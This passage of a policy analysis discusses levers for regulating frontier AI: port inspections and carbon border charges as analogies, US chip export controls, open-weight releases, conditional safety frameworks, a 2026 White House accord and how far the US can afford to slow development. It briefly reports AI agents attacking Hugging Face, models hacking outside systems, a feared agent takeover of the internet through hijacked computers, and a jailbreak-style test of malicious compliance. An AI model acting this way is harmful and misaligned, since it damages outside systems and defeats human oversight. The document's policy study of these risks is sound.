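Liberia and Panama, two of the largest open registries, now both have a reason to be selective. Panama's 338 detentions were close to the white-list limit of 369, so if it stopped checking its ships, all its customers could soon face more inspections. In *Flagging Standards*, DeSombre found that efforts to exclude low-standard ships push open registries to raise their standards, but that traditional maritime states lower theirs somewhat to compete.

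The evidence that inspections make ships safer is fairly good but incomplete. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied 874 repeat inspections and found 63 per cent fewer faults the next time. Some owners might have made the repairs anyway. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (2007) used 183,819 inspections and could measure an effect on only the most serious accidents.

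Inspectors also miss many dangerous ships. According to research reported by TradeWinds, more than 70 per cent of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year. Other ships avoid the system. The Paris MoU warns of ships that pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port, and of others with false flags or fraudulent certificates.

### Charging for carbon at the border

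The EU's carbon border charge makes importers pay for the emissions from producing certain goods abroad. It entered its definitive phase in January 2026 and covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 as it withdraws free emissions allowances from its own producers.

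Suppose a foreign steelmaker emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, and a European allowance to emit one tonne costs €80. The importer would owe a full charge of €160 per tonne of steel. If the steelmaker had paid €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the charge would fall to €100. The foreign government would then collect €60 that would otherwise have gone to Europe, which gives it a reason to adopt its own carbon price.

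Some governments appear to have responded. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026) compared 163 countries between 2014 and 2025 and found that an extra percentage point of exposure to the charge raised a country's probability of adopting a carbon price by about 2 per cent. The effect came mainly from richer countries, and a government could announce a carbon price too low to change much. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that the EU's new rules for deducting foreign carbon prices explicitly include Turkey's scheme. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies worldwide, seven more than a year earlier, though many are unrelated to the EU.

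Exporters can reduce the charge without reducing emissions, by sending their cleanest goods to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, estimates that China's exports would incur charges of €1,385 million in 2034 at its average emissions, but only €303 million if it sent its lowest-carbon products. This would be fairly easy, because the covered exports make up only 0.8 per cent of China's flat steel production.

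Exporters can also avoid the EU's carbon border charge on steel by shipping finished products that contain it. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) announced a provisional deal with the European Parliament in December to strengthen the charge. The News International's *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee* (2026) reports that the deal would extend the charge to 417 downstream goods from January 2028.

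Exporting countries dislike paying for another government's policy. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) reports that India and South Africa have repeatedly objected to the charge as unilateral, and that it is more widely seen as unfair to developing countries.

### Where the border is for an AI service

Foreign AI models are harder to control at the border than ships, which have to enter a port, or steel, which has to pass customs. A British user can send a question to a foreign model and get the answer in seconds. Blocking the connection works poorly, as Italy's ChatGPT ban showed. A government has more control over the cloud companies that host a model, the app stores and payment firms that help sell it, and the employers, banks and hospitals that use it.

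A regulator could borrow most of the port-state system. It could test foreign models on sale in Britain, order hosts to suspend any model with a serious flaw until its developer fixed it, and publish each developer's record. A developer with a good record could get faster approval. The regulator would have to buy access anonymously and repeat the tests, because a developer can change a model after an inspection far more easily than an owner can rebuild a ship.

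The carbon charge is a poorer guide to regulating dangerous capabilities. Paying for a tonne of carbon dioxide makes sense because someone else can cut a tonne instead, but a fee would not make it acceptable to sell a model that helps people build weapons. The charge's deduction for carbon prices paid abroad is more useful. If Britain likewise accepted equivalent tests carried out abroad, foreign governments would have a reason to offer them.

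Companies could also evade an AI rule in some of the same ways. A developer could sell its tested model in Britain and an untested one everywhere else, just as a steelmaker can reserve its cleanest steel for Europe. Only British users would then be safer. A foreign company could also build an untested model into accounting or medical software, so the rule would need to cover products that contain AI as well as models sold on their own.

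### What American chip controls restrict

Computing power offers another point of control, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips to hold back Chinese AI, but it has not made access conditional on safety testing. Its controls therefore provide evidence about whether withholding chips can limit AI development elsewhere, but not about whether developers would accept safety rules in return for chips.

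ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the main controls to 2022, when the Biden administration began requiring licences for certain advanced chips bound for China. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

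According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the controls also require exporters to get a licence to supply a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. But until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a foreign data centre.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to such companies. Foreign data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies there are exempt if they meet reporting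 requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that some provisions were unexpected and will greatly affect many industries.

### Whether the chip controls work

China appears to be short of advanced chips. Chhabra (2025) testified for Anthropic in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis estimating that Huawei's output has 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. *2028* also says that executives at leading Chinese developers name the shortage as a main constraint.

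Anthropic competes with those developers and wants tighter controls, and the executives have their own reasons to ask for more chips. Their accounts agree even though their interests in the policy are opposed. It is harder to say how much the shortage has slowed China. Its frontier AI was only about seven months behind America's in April 2026, after more than three years of controls. Anthropic attributes the small gap to loopholes and the copying of American models, and thinks ending both could extend America's lead to between 12 and 24 months.

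Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up there. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, that would be about a million chips. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Taiwan records exports by where it ships them, while China records imports by where they were made, so the gap suggests that many servers reach China through other countries.

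Some of that trade is in ordinary servers, which are legal to export. But Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they contain AI chips. Their total is uncertain, because they sell data on the chip industry and some of the trade in 2026 may have been in licensed H200s. They also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

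The November rule has already had some effect. Nanos and colleagues relay a report that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused related loans. These companies seem to have acted within weeks because they feared losing access to American chips.

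### The case that controls build up China's chipmakers

Critics argue that export controls push China to develop the alternative chip supply they were meant to deny it. A Chinese developer that could buy Nvidia chips would have little reason to use worse ones from Huawei. If it can't, it becomes a loyal Huawei customer, reports faults and adapts its software, which gives Huawei the revenue and experience to improve. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, says the restrictions may be giving Chinese chipmakers something that subsidies never could. Once those chipmakers can supply both China and other countries, Washington will have lost its leverage. Frequent policy changes add to the problem, because a Chinese company allowed to buy American chips this year can't count on getting them next year.

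Suppose a country could import 100 units of computing power a year and makes 10 itself. A ban leaves it with 10. If customers who can no longer buy abroad help its chipmakers double their output every year, they will make 160 units in the fourth year after the ban, more than the country could import before it. But if foreign output also doubles every year, the country could have imported 1,600 units that year without the ban, so it will still have only a tenth of what it could have imported.

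The critics are right only if Chinese output grows faster than foreign output. The forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's implies that it will grow more slowly, at least until 2027. Anthropic also points out that China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls, and that it still lacks the most advanced manufacturing equipment. A longer forecast would be much less certain. Chip controls therefore look more useful to a government that needs leverage for a few years than to one that wants it permanently. A safety rule that relies on them should be reviewed as Chinese chips improve.

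### Why open-weight models resist these tools

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A government can order the developer to delete its copy, but thousands of other copies may remain. Users can also remove the safeguards, rename the model or adapt it until its origin is hard to recognise.

A government can still influence large-scale use of the model. One person can run a small model on a home computer, but serving a million customers takes a data centre, staff and a way to collect payments. Regulators can require the data centre's owner to test the model or refuse to host it, and require large companies to record which models they use. These measures will affect banks and airlines much more than criminals, who need only one copy of the model.

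The other opportunity is the next release, because a downloaded model soon falls behind newer ones. A developer that agrees to test its next model before publishing it can limit how dangerous open-weight models become. Chip controls may also delay that model, since training it takes more computing power than running an old one. Anthropic says that Chinese developers seem to be keeping more of their best models private. Selling access to those models abroad would make the developers depend on foreign customers and payment systems, which would give other governments more control over them.

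Governments have good reason to leave most open models alone. Researchers can examine them directly, hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to an outside company, and small businesses can adapt them cheaply. Open models also strengthen a government's position against the leading developers. Reynolds worries that companies will withhold their products from Britain, but that threat is weaker if British customers can download an open model that is nearly as good.

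The case for restricting open-weight releases rests on the most dangerous capabilities and on the permanence of a release. A company that finds a serious flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user that day, while people with an open-weight copy can ignore the fix. Anthropic cites a government test in which testers used a common trick, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because the developers also trained their models differently.

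The benefits of openness probably outweigh the risk when a model adds little to what criminals can already do. But if a model could help a novice cause mass casualties, testing it before release is far more valuable than anything a regulator can do afterwards.

### Retaliation, capture and wasted subsidies

Other governments may retaliate against these measures. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, supports the November chip rule but asks whether Beijing will retaliate. China could do so by withholding licences, which Chhabra notes America and its allies depend on for critical minerals, rare earths and magnets. A small country that barred a large country's AI models would be more vulnerable to retaliation. It could reduce the risk by applying the same published tests to every developer, including its own.

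Established developers may also seek conditions for contracts or legal protection that only they can meet. Anthropic's arguments for chip controls may be sound, but tighter controls would also hold back some of its cheapest competitors. Nvidia has the opposite interest because the controls reduce its sales. A regulator should consider what each company stands to gain and check its claims against independent evidence. It should also base rewards on test results, since requiring a large compliance department would exclude small developers whose models are just as safe.

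Subsidies often go to companies that would have stayed anyway, as Europe's free carbon allowances did. If a government pays ten developers £20 million a year each and only two would otherwise have left, it spends £200 million a year to keep two developers, or £100 million a year for each. It can waste less by paying for things that are useful whoever receives them, such as protection against theft, and by ending other payments if companies that don't receive them also stay.

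## Voluntary commitments that lapse when rivals do not follow

A company that has only promised to follow a safety rule can leave by changing its mind. It keeps its offices, chips and right to sell, so the value of leaving, W, equals the value of staying, V. The cost of moving, m, becomes R, the value of the reputation, staff and customers it would lose by breaking its word. The participation constraint, V − c ≥ W − m, then reduces to

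c ≤ R

Suppose a developer promises not to train a stronger model until its safeguards are ready. It loses 3 by waiting and would lose 4 by breaking the promise, so it waits. If a rival goes ahead, the developer starts to lose customers, and its loss from waiting might rise to 6. R, its loss from breaking the promise, may fall at the same time, because employees who resent the broken promise have no stricter company to join.

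A developer can expect to lose less by breaking the promise in secret. If outsiders have a 50 per cent chance of finding out, its average loss from a secret breach is only 2, so it would cheat even when waiting meant losing 3.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that makes some safeguards depend on what competitors do.

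Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its current protections on models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, Anthropic would extend those protections to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter and would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND, which should stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

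Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own. An appendix contains commitments meant to keep Anthropic in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. When version 3.0 appeared, Time reported that Anthropic had also promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

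A clause that OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 lets the company lower its strict default safeguards if it confirms that a rival has developed or released a model with the same dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

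Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework says that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole field applies them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

| Framework | What depends on rivals | Trigger | Required disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Following the stricter industry recommendations | Confidence that other relevant developers are following them | Regular risk reports, with redactions |
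| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards for a dangerous capability | A rival has the capability without comparable safeguards | The change itself, and evidence that OpenAI is still more protective |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption of the framework's protocols | Others fail to adopt similar ones; no threshold given | None specified for this case |

OpenAI's clause lets it weaken its safeguards only after a rival has released a model with weaker ones, and its own must stay stronger than the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and a rival released a similar model with safeguards scoring 3, OpenAI could drop to just above 3. The condition about overall risk is a weak check because OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. Five developers could each conclude that their own contribution to the danger was small, even if together they made it much worse.

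### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic could loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

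The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but a footnote contained an exception. Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. It said that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

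Critics replied that the old policy stated clearly when the company would pause. They had read it as unconditional, and said Anthropic could have written a conditional promise from the start if it had meant one. The footnote weakens this objection a little, but few readers would have guessed from it that the main promise would disappear. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen, but it changed the policy because it expected that to happen.

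Anthropic's old and new policies differ most when the company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. The old policy required it to keep its strict safeguards unless it had reason to think a rival was behaving dangerously. Under the new one, it doesn't have to apply the strictest safeguards until it is confident its rivals are behaving well. Developers reveal little about their unreleased models, so Anthropic will find it hard to reach that confidence.

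Anthropic (2026) clarified in April, after readers asked, that the company can still choose to pause, and in November it delayed a training run that the policy didn't require it to delay. But outsiders can't rely on a pause that depends on what the company thinks best at the time.

### Two readings of a conditional promise

One view is that these clauses encourage each developer to wait for another to break its promise. Suppose five developers each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise, whatever the others do. If the promises are unconditional, an average of 4.5 developers will keep them. If a single breach releases all five, the promise survives only if nobody breaks it. The chance of that is about 59 per cent, and the average falls to about three. A developer that wants to be released also has a reason to interpret a rival's conduct uncharitably.

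The other view is that a condition makes a strict promise feasible. The calculation above assumes that developers would keep an unconditional promise after a rival had broken it. In the example at the start of this section, the developer would not, because it would then lose 6 by waiting and only 4 by breaking its word. An unconditional promise would have lasted no longer than a conditional one, and it would have misled anyone relying on it. A board that foresaw this might refuse to promise anything.

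A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards if rivals do not match them weakens its promise only if the company would otherwise have kept the safeguards on its own. The clause does less damage if it specifies which rivals count, what evidence of their conduct is enough, and how far the company may lower its safeguards. OpenAI's clause limits how far it may lower them, while Google DeepMind's specifies none of the three.

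### When "I will if you will" works

Suppose two firms choose each month between strict and relaxed safety standards. Each gains when the other is strict, because an accident at either would damage the whole industry. The table gives illustrative monthly payoffs, with firm A's first.

| | Firm B is strict | Firm B is relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is strict | 8, 8 | 3, 9 |
| Firm A is relaxed | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

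Each firm earns more by being relaxed, whatever the other does, so neither will adopt the strict standard alone. Both earn 6, although each would earn 8 if both were strict.

Now suppose each firm publishes a promise to be strict as long as the other is. If only one firm makes the promise, neither has to be strict and both still get 6, so the firm that promised loses nothing. If both make it, both get 8. Either firm could then gain 1 a month by cheating, but the other would relax its own standard when it found out, and the cheat would get 6 instead of 8.

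Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays secret long enough. A firm that cheats gains 1 a month until the other firm finds out and loses 2 a month afterwards. If the firms expect to compete for 24 months, a cheating firm comes out ahead only if it stays undetected for more than 16 months. If they expect the race to last six months, the threshold falls to four. If both know exactly when the race will end, the arrangement can collapse even earlier, because each expects the other to cheat near the end.

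Firms need to check on each other even if neither wants to cheat. Suppose customers and staff punish a firm that is relaxed while its rival is strict, so that it gets 7 instead of 9. Each firm would now rather be strict if the other is. But if A is strict and B is not, A gets only 3. So being strict is better for A only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that B is strict too. Two well-meaning firms could both stay relaxed because neither can see what the other is doing.

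Some safeguards also become less demanding as more developers adopt them. Anthropic says in its policy that developers under a credible industry-wide regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Each could then guard only against outsiders.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies' signatories were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

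Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They also prevent models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
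3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, but it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

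David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, argued for this approach before the accord. In mid-September he told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission. After the signing, he said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

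There is a good case for Sacks's position. Developers know their own models better than any official does, and they can change their controls faster than Congress can change a law. A chief executive who calls for slower development but doesn't slow down also invites suspicion that the real aim is to slow competitors.

In the two-firm example, either firm could be strict alone, but it would get 3 instead of 6. Sacks's question seems to overlook this. The firms would need to act together, and that may indeed require the government's permission. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

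Critics of the accord object to the industry policing itself, which Trump praised as "tremendous self-policing". A Newsweek commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), called morality perhaps the last word anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms. Basu notes that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

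The accord probably requires its signatories to change little. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that they already followed several of the practices it contains, and that such controls don't always work. OpenAI already had some of these controls in place when its models attacked Hugging Face.

The accord also does little to help the companies check on one another. Each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, so a rival might never learn that an audit had gone badly. Outsiders can at least check whether each company has hired external auditors by the later deadline of 31 December.

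### How well companies kept earlier promises

In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

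The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that protected its model weights well but said nothing about it would score zero. But a rival deciding whether to keep a conditional promise would have had to rely on the same public information.

American chemical companies also made voluntary commitments after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, through a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and perhaps more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections and did not expel members for poor performance.

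Companies can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days past its policy's three-month limit, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the limit to six months. In May 2025, eight days before putting its next security standard into effect, it narrowed the range of insiders that the standard had to guard against. Anthropic published both changes, and the lapses were small, but nobody outside the company could have stopped it from making larger changes.

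### Whether good practice spreads

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of competition, a "race to the top" in which responsible companies attract better staff and rivals copy them to keep up. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

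In the formula, such recruits raise R for every company, because a developer that drops a safeguard loses people to one that keeps it. That could sustain a promise without any conditional clause. But Amodei gives no figures, and his company benefits if people believe him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite a safety practice just to appeal to Anthropic, giving its rivals a false idea of what recruits want. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes others to build powerful AI faster. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz also considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

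In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, a recent test of voluntary commitments. The evaluators had started work by November. Embedded evaluators are outside experts with continuing access to a company, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

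Other companies moved in the same direction within weeks. The accord called for external auditors before the end of September, and OpenAI backed in-house auditors in October. The timing fits Amodei's theory, but it may instead reflect the pressure every developer faced from the public and the White House after the Hugging Face attack. An external auditor under the accord could also have much less access than an embedded evaluator.

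A better test would compare companies that had lost many recruits to Anthropic with companies that had lost few, and see whether the first group admitted evaluators sooner. It would also look at practices that delay a developer by months. Publishing a safety framework required little sacrifice, and the practice spread quickly. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind the following May. But clauses that let a company loosen its safeguards when rivals are careless spread almost as fast, appearing in all three frameworks between October 2024 and April 2025, so companies may copy these clauses from one another as readily as they copy safeguards.

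Even if embedded evaluators don't spread through hiring, they could do the checking that conditional promises need. In the two-firm example, evaluators who discovered cheating within two months would make cheating unprofitable until the last three months of the race. But both firms would need evaluators who were free to tell the other firm about a breach. By admitting evaluators first, Anthropic lets rivals learn more about its conduct but learns nothing new about theirs.

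The evaluators' independence matters too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of its board, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Giving the Trust a similar power over embedded evaluators would make it harder for managers to choose lenient ones. A company can still dismiss voluntary evaluators, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. Rivals would probably notice a dismissal but might not notice if the company gradually reduced the evaluators' access.

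## How far one country can slow AI development on its own

A government can make all its own developers slow down at once, which solves one problem that undermines company promises, but it has no such power over developers abroad. The United States has the most to decide, since its companies lead in AI, followed by China's. The US government's outside option is to let its companies work at full speed, so it will accept a slowdown only if the extra safety is worth at least as much as what it gives up by delaying. Most of the dispute is about how much of its lead the country would lose.

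A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the capability that the leader has now. Suppose the United States leads China by six months and wants to keep two months of that lead so that it has time to react if China builds something dangerous. Its rules can then delay American developers by at most four months.

The rule may fit if the follower slows down too. Chinese developers learn from American models, so part of an American delay may pass to them. The condition is

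delay × (1 − share passed on) ≤ lead − reserve

Suppose American developers would have automated AI research in July 2027 and Chinese developers in January 2028. A rule that delays American developers by five months moves their date to December 2027. If 40 per cent of that delay passes on to Chinese developers, their date slips by two months to March, and the American lead shrinks from six months to three, a loss the United States can accept. If none of it passes on, the lead shrinks to one month.

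The table gives the longest delay the United States could afford, in months, with two months in reserve.

| Lead | Nothing passed on | 20% passed on | 40% passed on | 60% passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 6 months | 4 | 5 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 8 months | 6 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |

### Estimates of the lead

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on its index of general ability. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and the data end in December 2025. CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine tests across five subjects, including two tests that developers could not have trained on. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* dates the testing to April 2026.

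Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

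At a Harvard forum that October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the United States' lead at about six months. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American competitiveness, agreed that the country was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

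Some of the disagreement comes from how people calculate the gap. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score rarely exactly matches one of the leader's. Suppose a Chinese model scores 145 in October, and the best American models scored 143 in January and 150 in May. The gap is nine months measured from the January model and five months measured from the May model. A straight line between the two American scores passes 145 in early February, which makes the gap about eight months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes these three methods and prefers fitting a smooth line.

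Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the general lead, but a government considering a slowdown should care most about the ability to automate AI research. The closest tests of that ability measure software engineering, and they cover only models that outsiders can use. Developers in either country may have better models in-house.

### The gap in computing power

The United States has a much larger advantage in computing power, though estimates of it vary even more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave America 77 per cent of total capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of about six to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at about nine to one. Sullivan said China makes only about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 per cent. If the 40 per cent is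 also relative to Nvidia, the effective ratio is only about 2.5 to one.

More computing power lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers, but the returns diminish. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. If so, the American company could cut its research computing by about 70 per cent and still work as fast as the Chinese one, so its lead would stay the same instead of growing.

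This estimate does not fit the record well. If American research had been nearly twice as fast for years, the gap between the models should have widened steadily. Either the speed advantage is smaller than Parrack thinks, or Chinese developers make up much of the difference by learning from American work. In the second case, slowing American development would also slow Chinese development.

Parrack discusses several ways the computing advantage could fail. For example, China might pool its chips while American companies remain rivals. If five American companies shared nine units of computing power equally, each would have 1.8, against one unit for a united Chinese project. Export controls might also break down during the slowdown.

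### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delays

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of AI agents could behave. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two making AI systems behave as intended. He believed a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about these dangers from the weaker models of the time.

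Two months later he outlined a law that would include a waiting period before a developer could use a new, significantly more capable AI model to improve future models. The waiting period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Meanwhile, the developer could continue its research with older models.

Amodei still opposes a general pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei holds that the United States has enough of an advantage over China that it can take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz agrees, although he criticises much of the rest of the plan.

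Anthropic has begun with smaller steps. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that this moved the start from November to January, and that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. The delay harms the United States even less than it harms Anthropic, because OpenAI and Google can carry on.

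### What the delays cost in time

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how far such measures would push back later milestones. Most of its figures come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model separately to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The estimate for a cap on computing comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

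| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
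| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% cap on the share of computing used to improve capabilities | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

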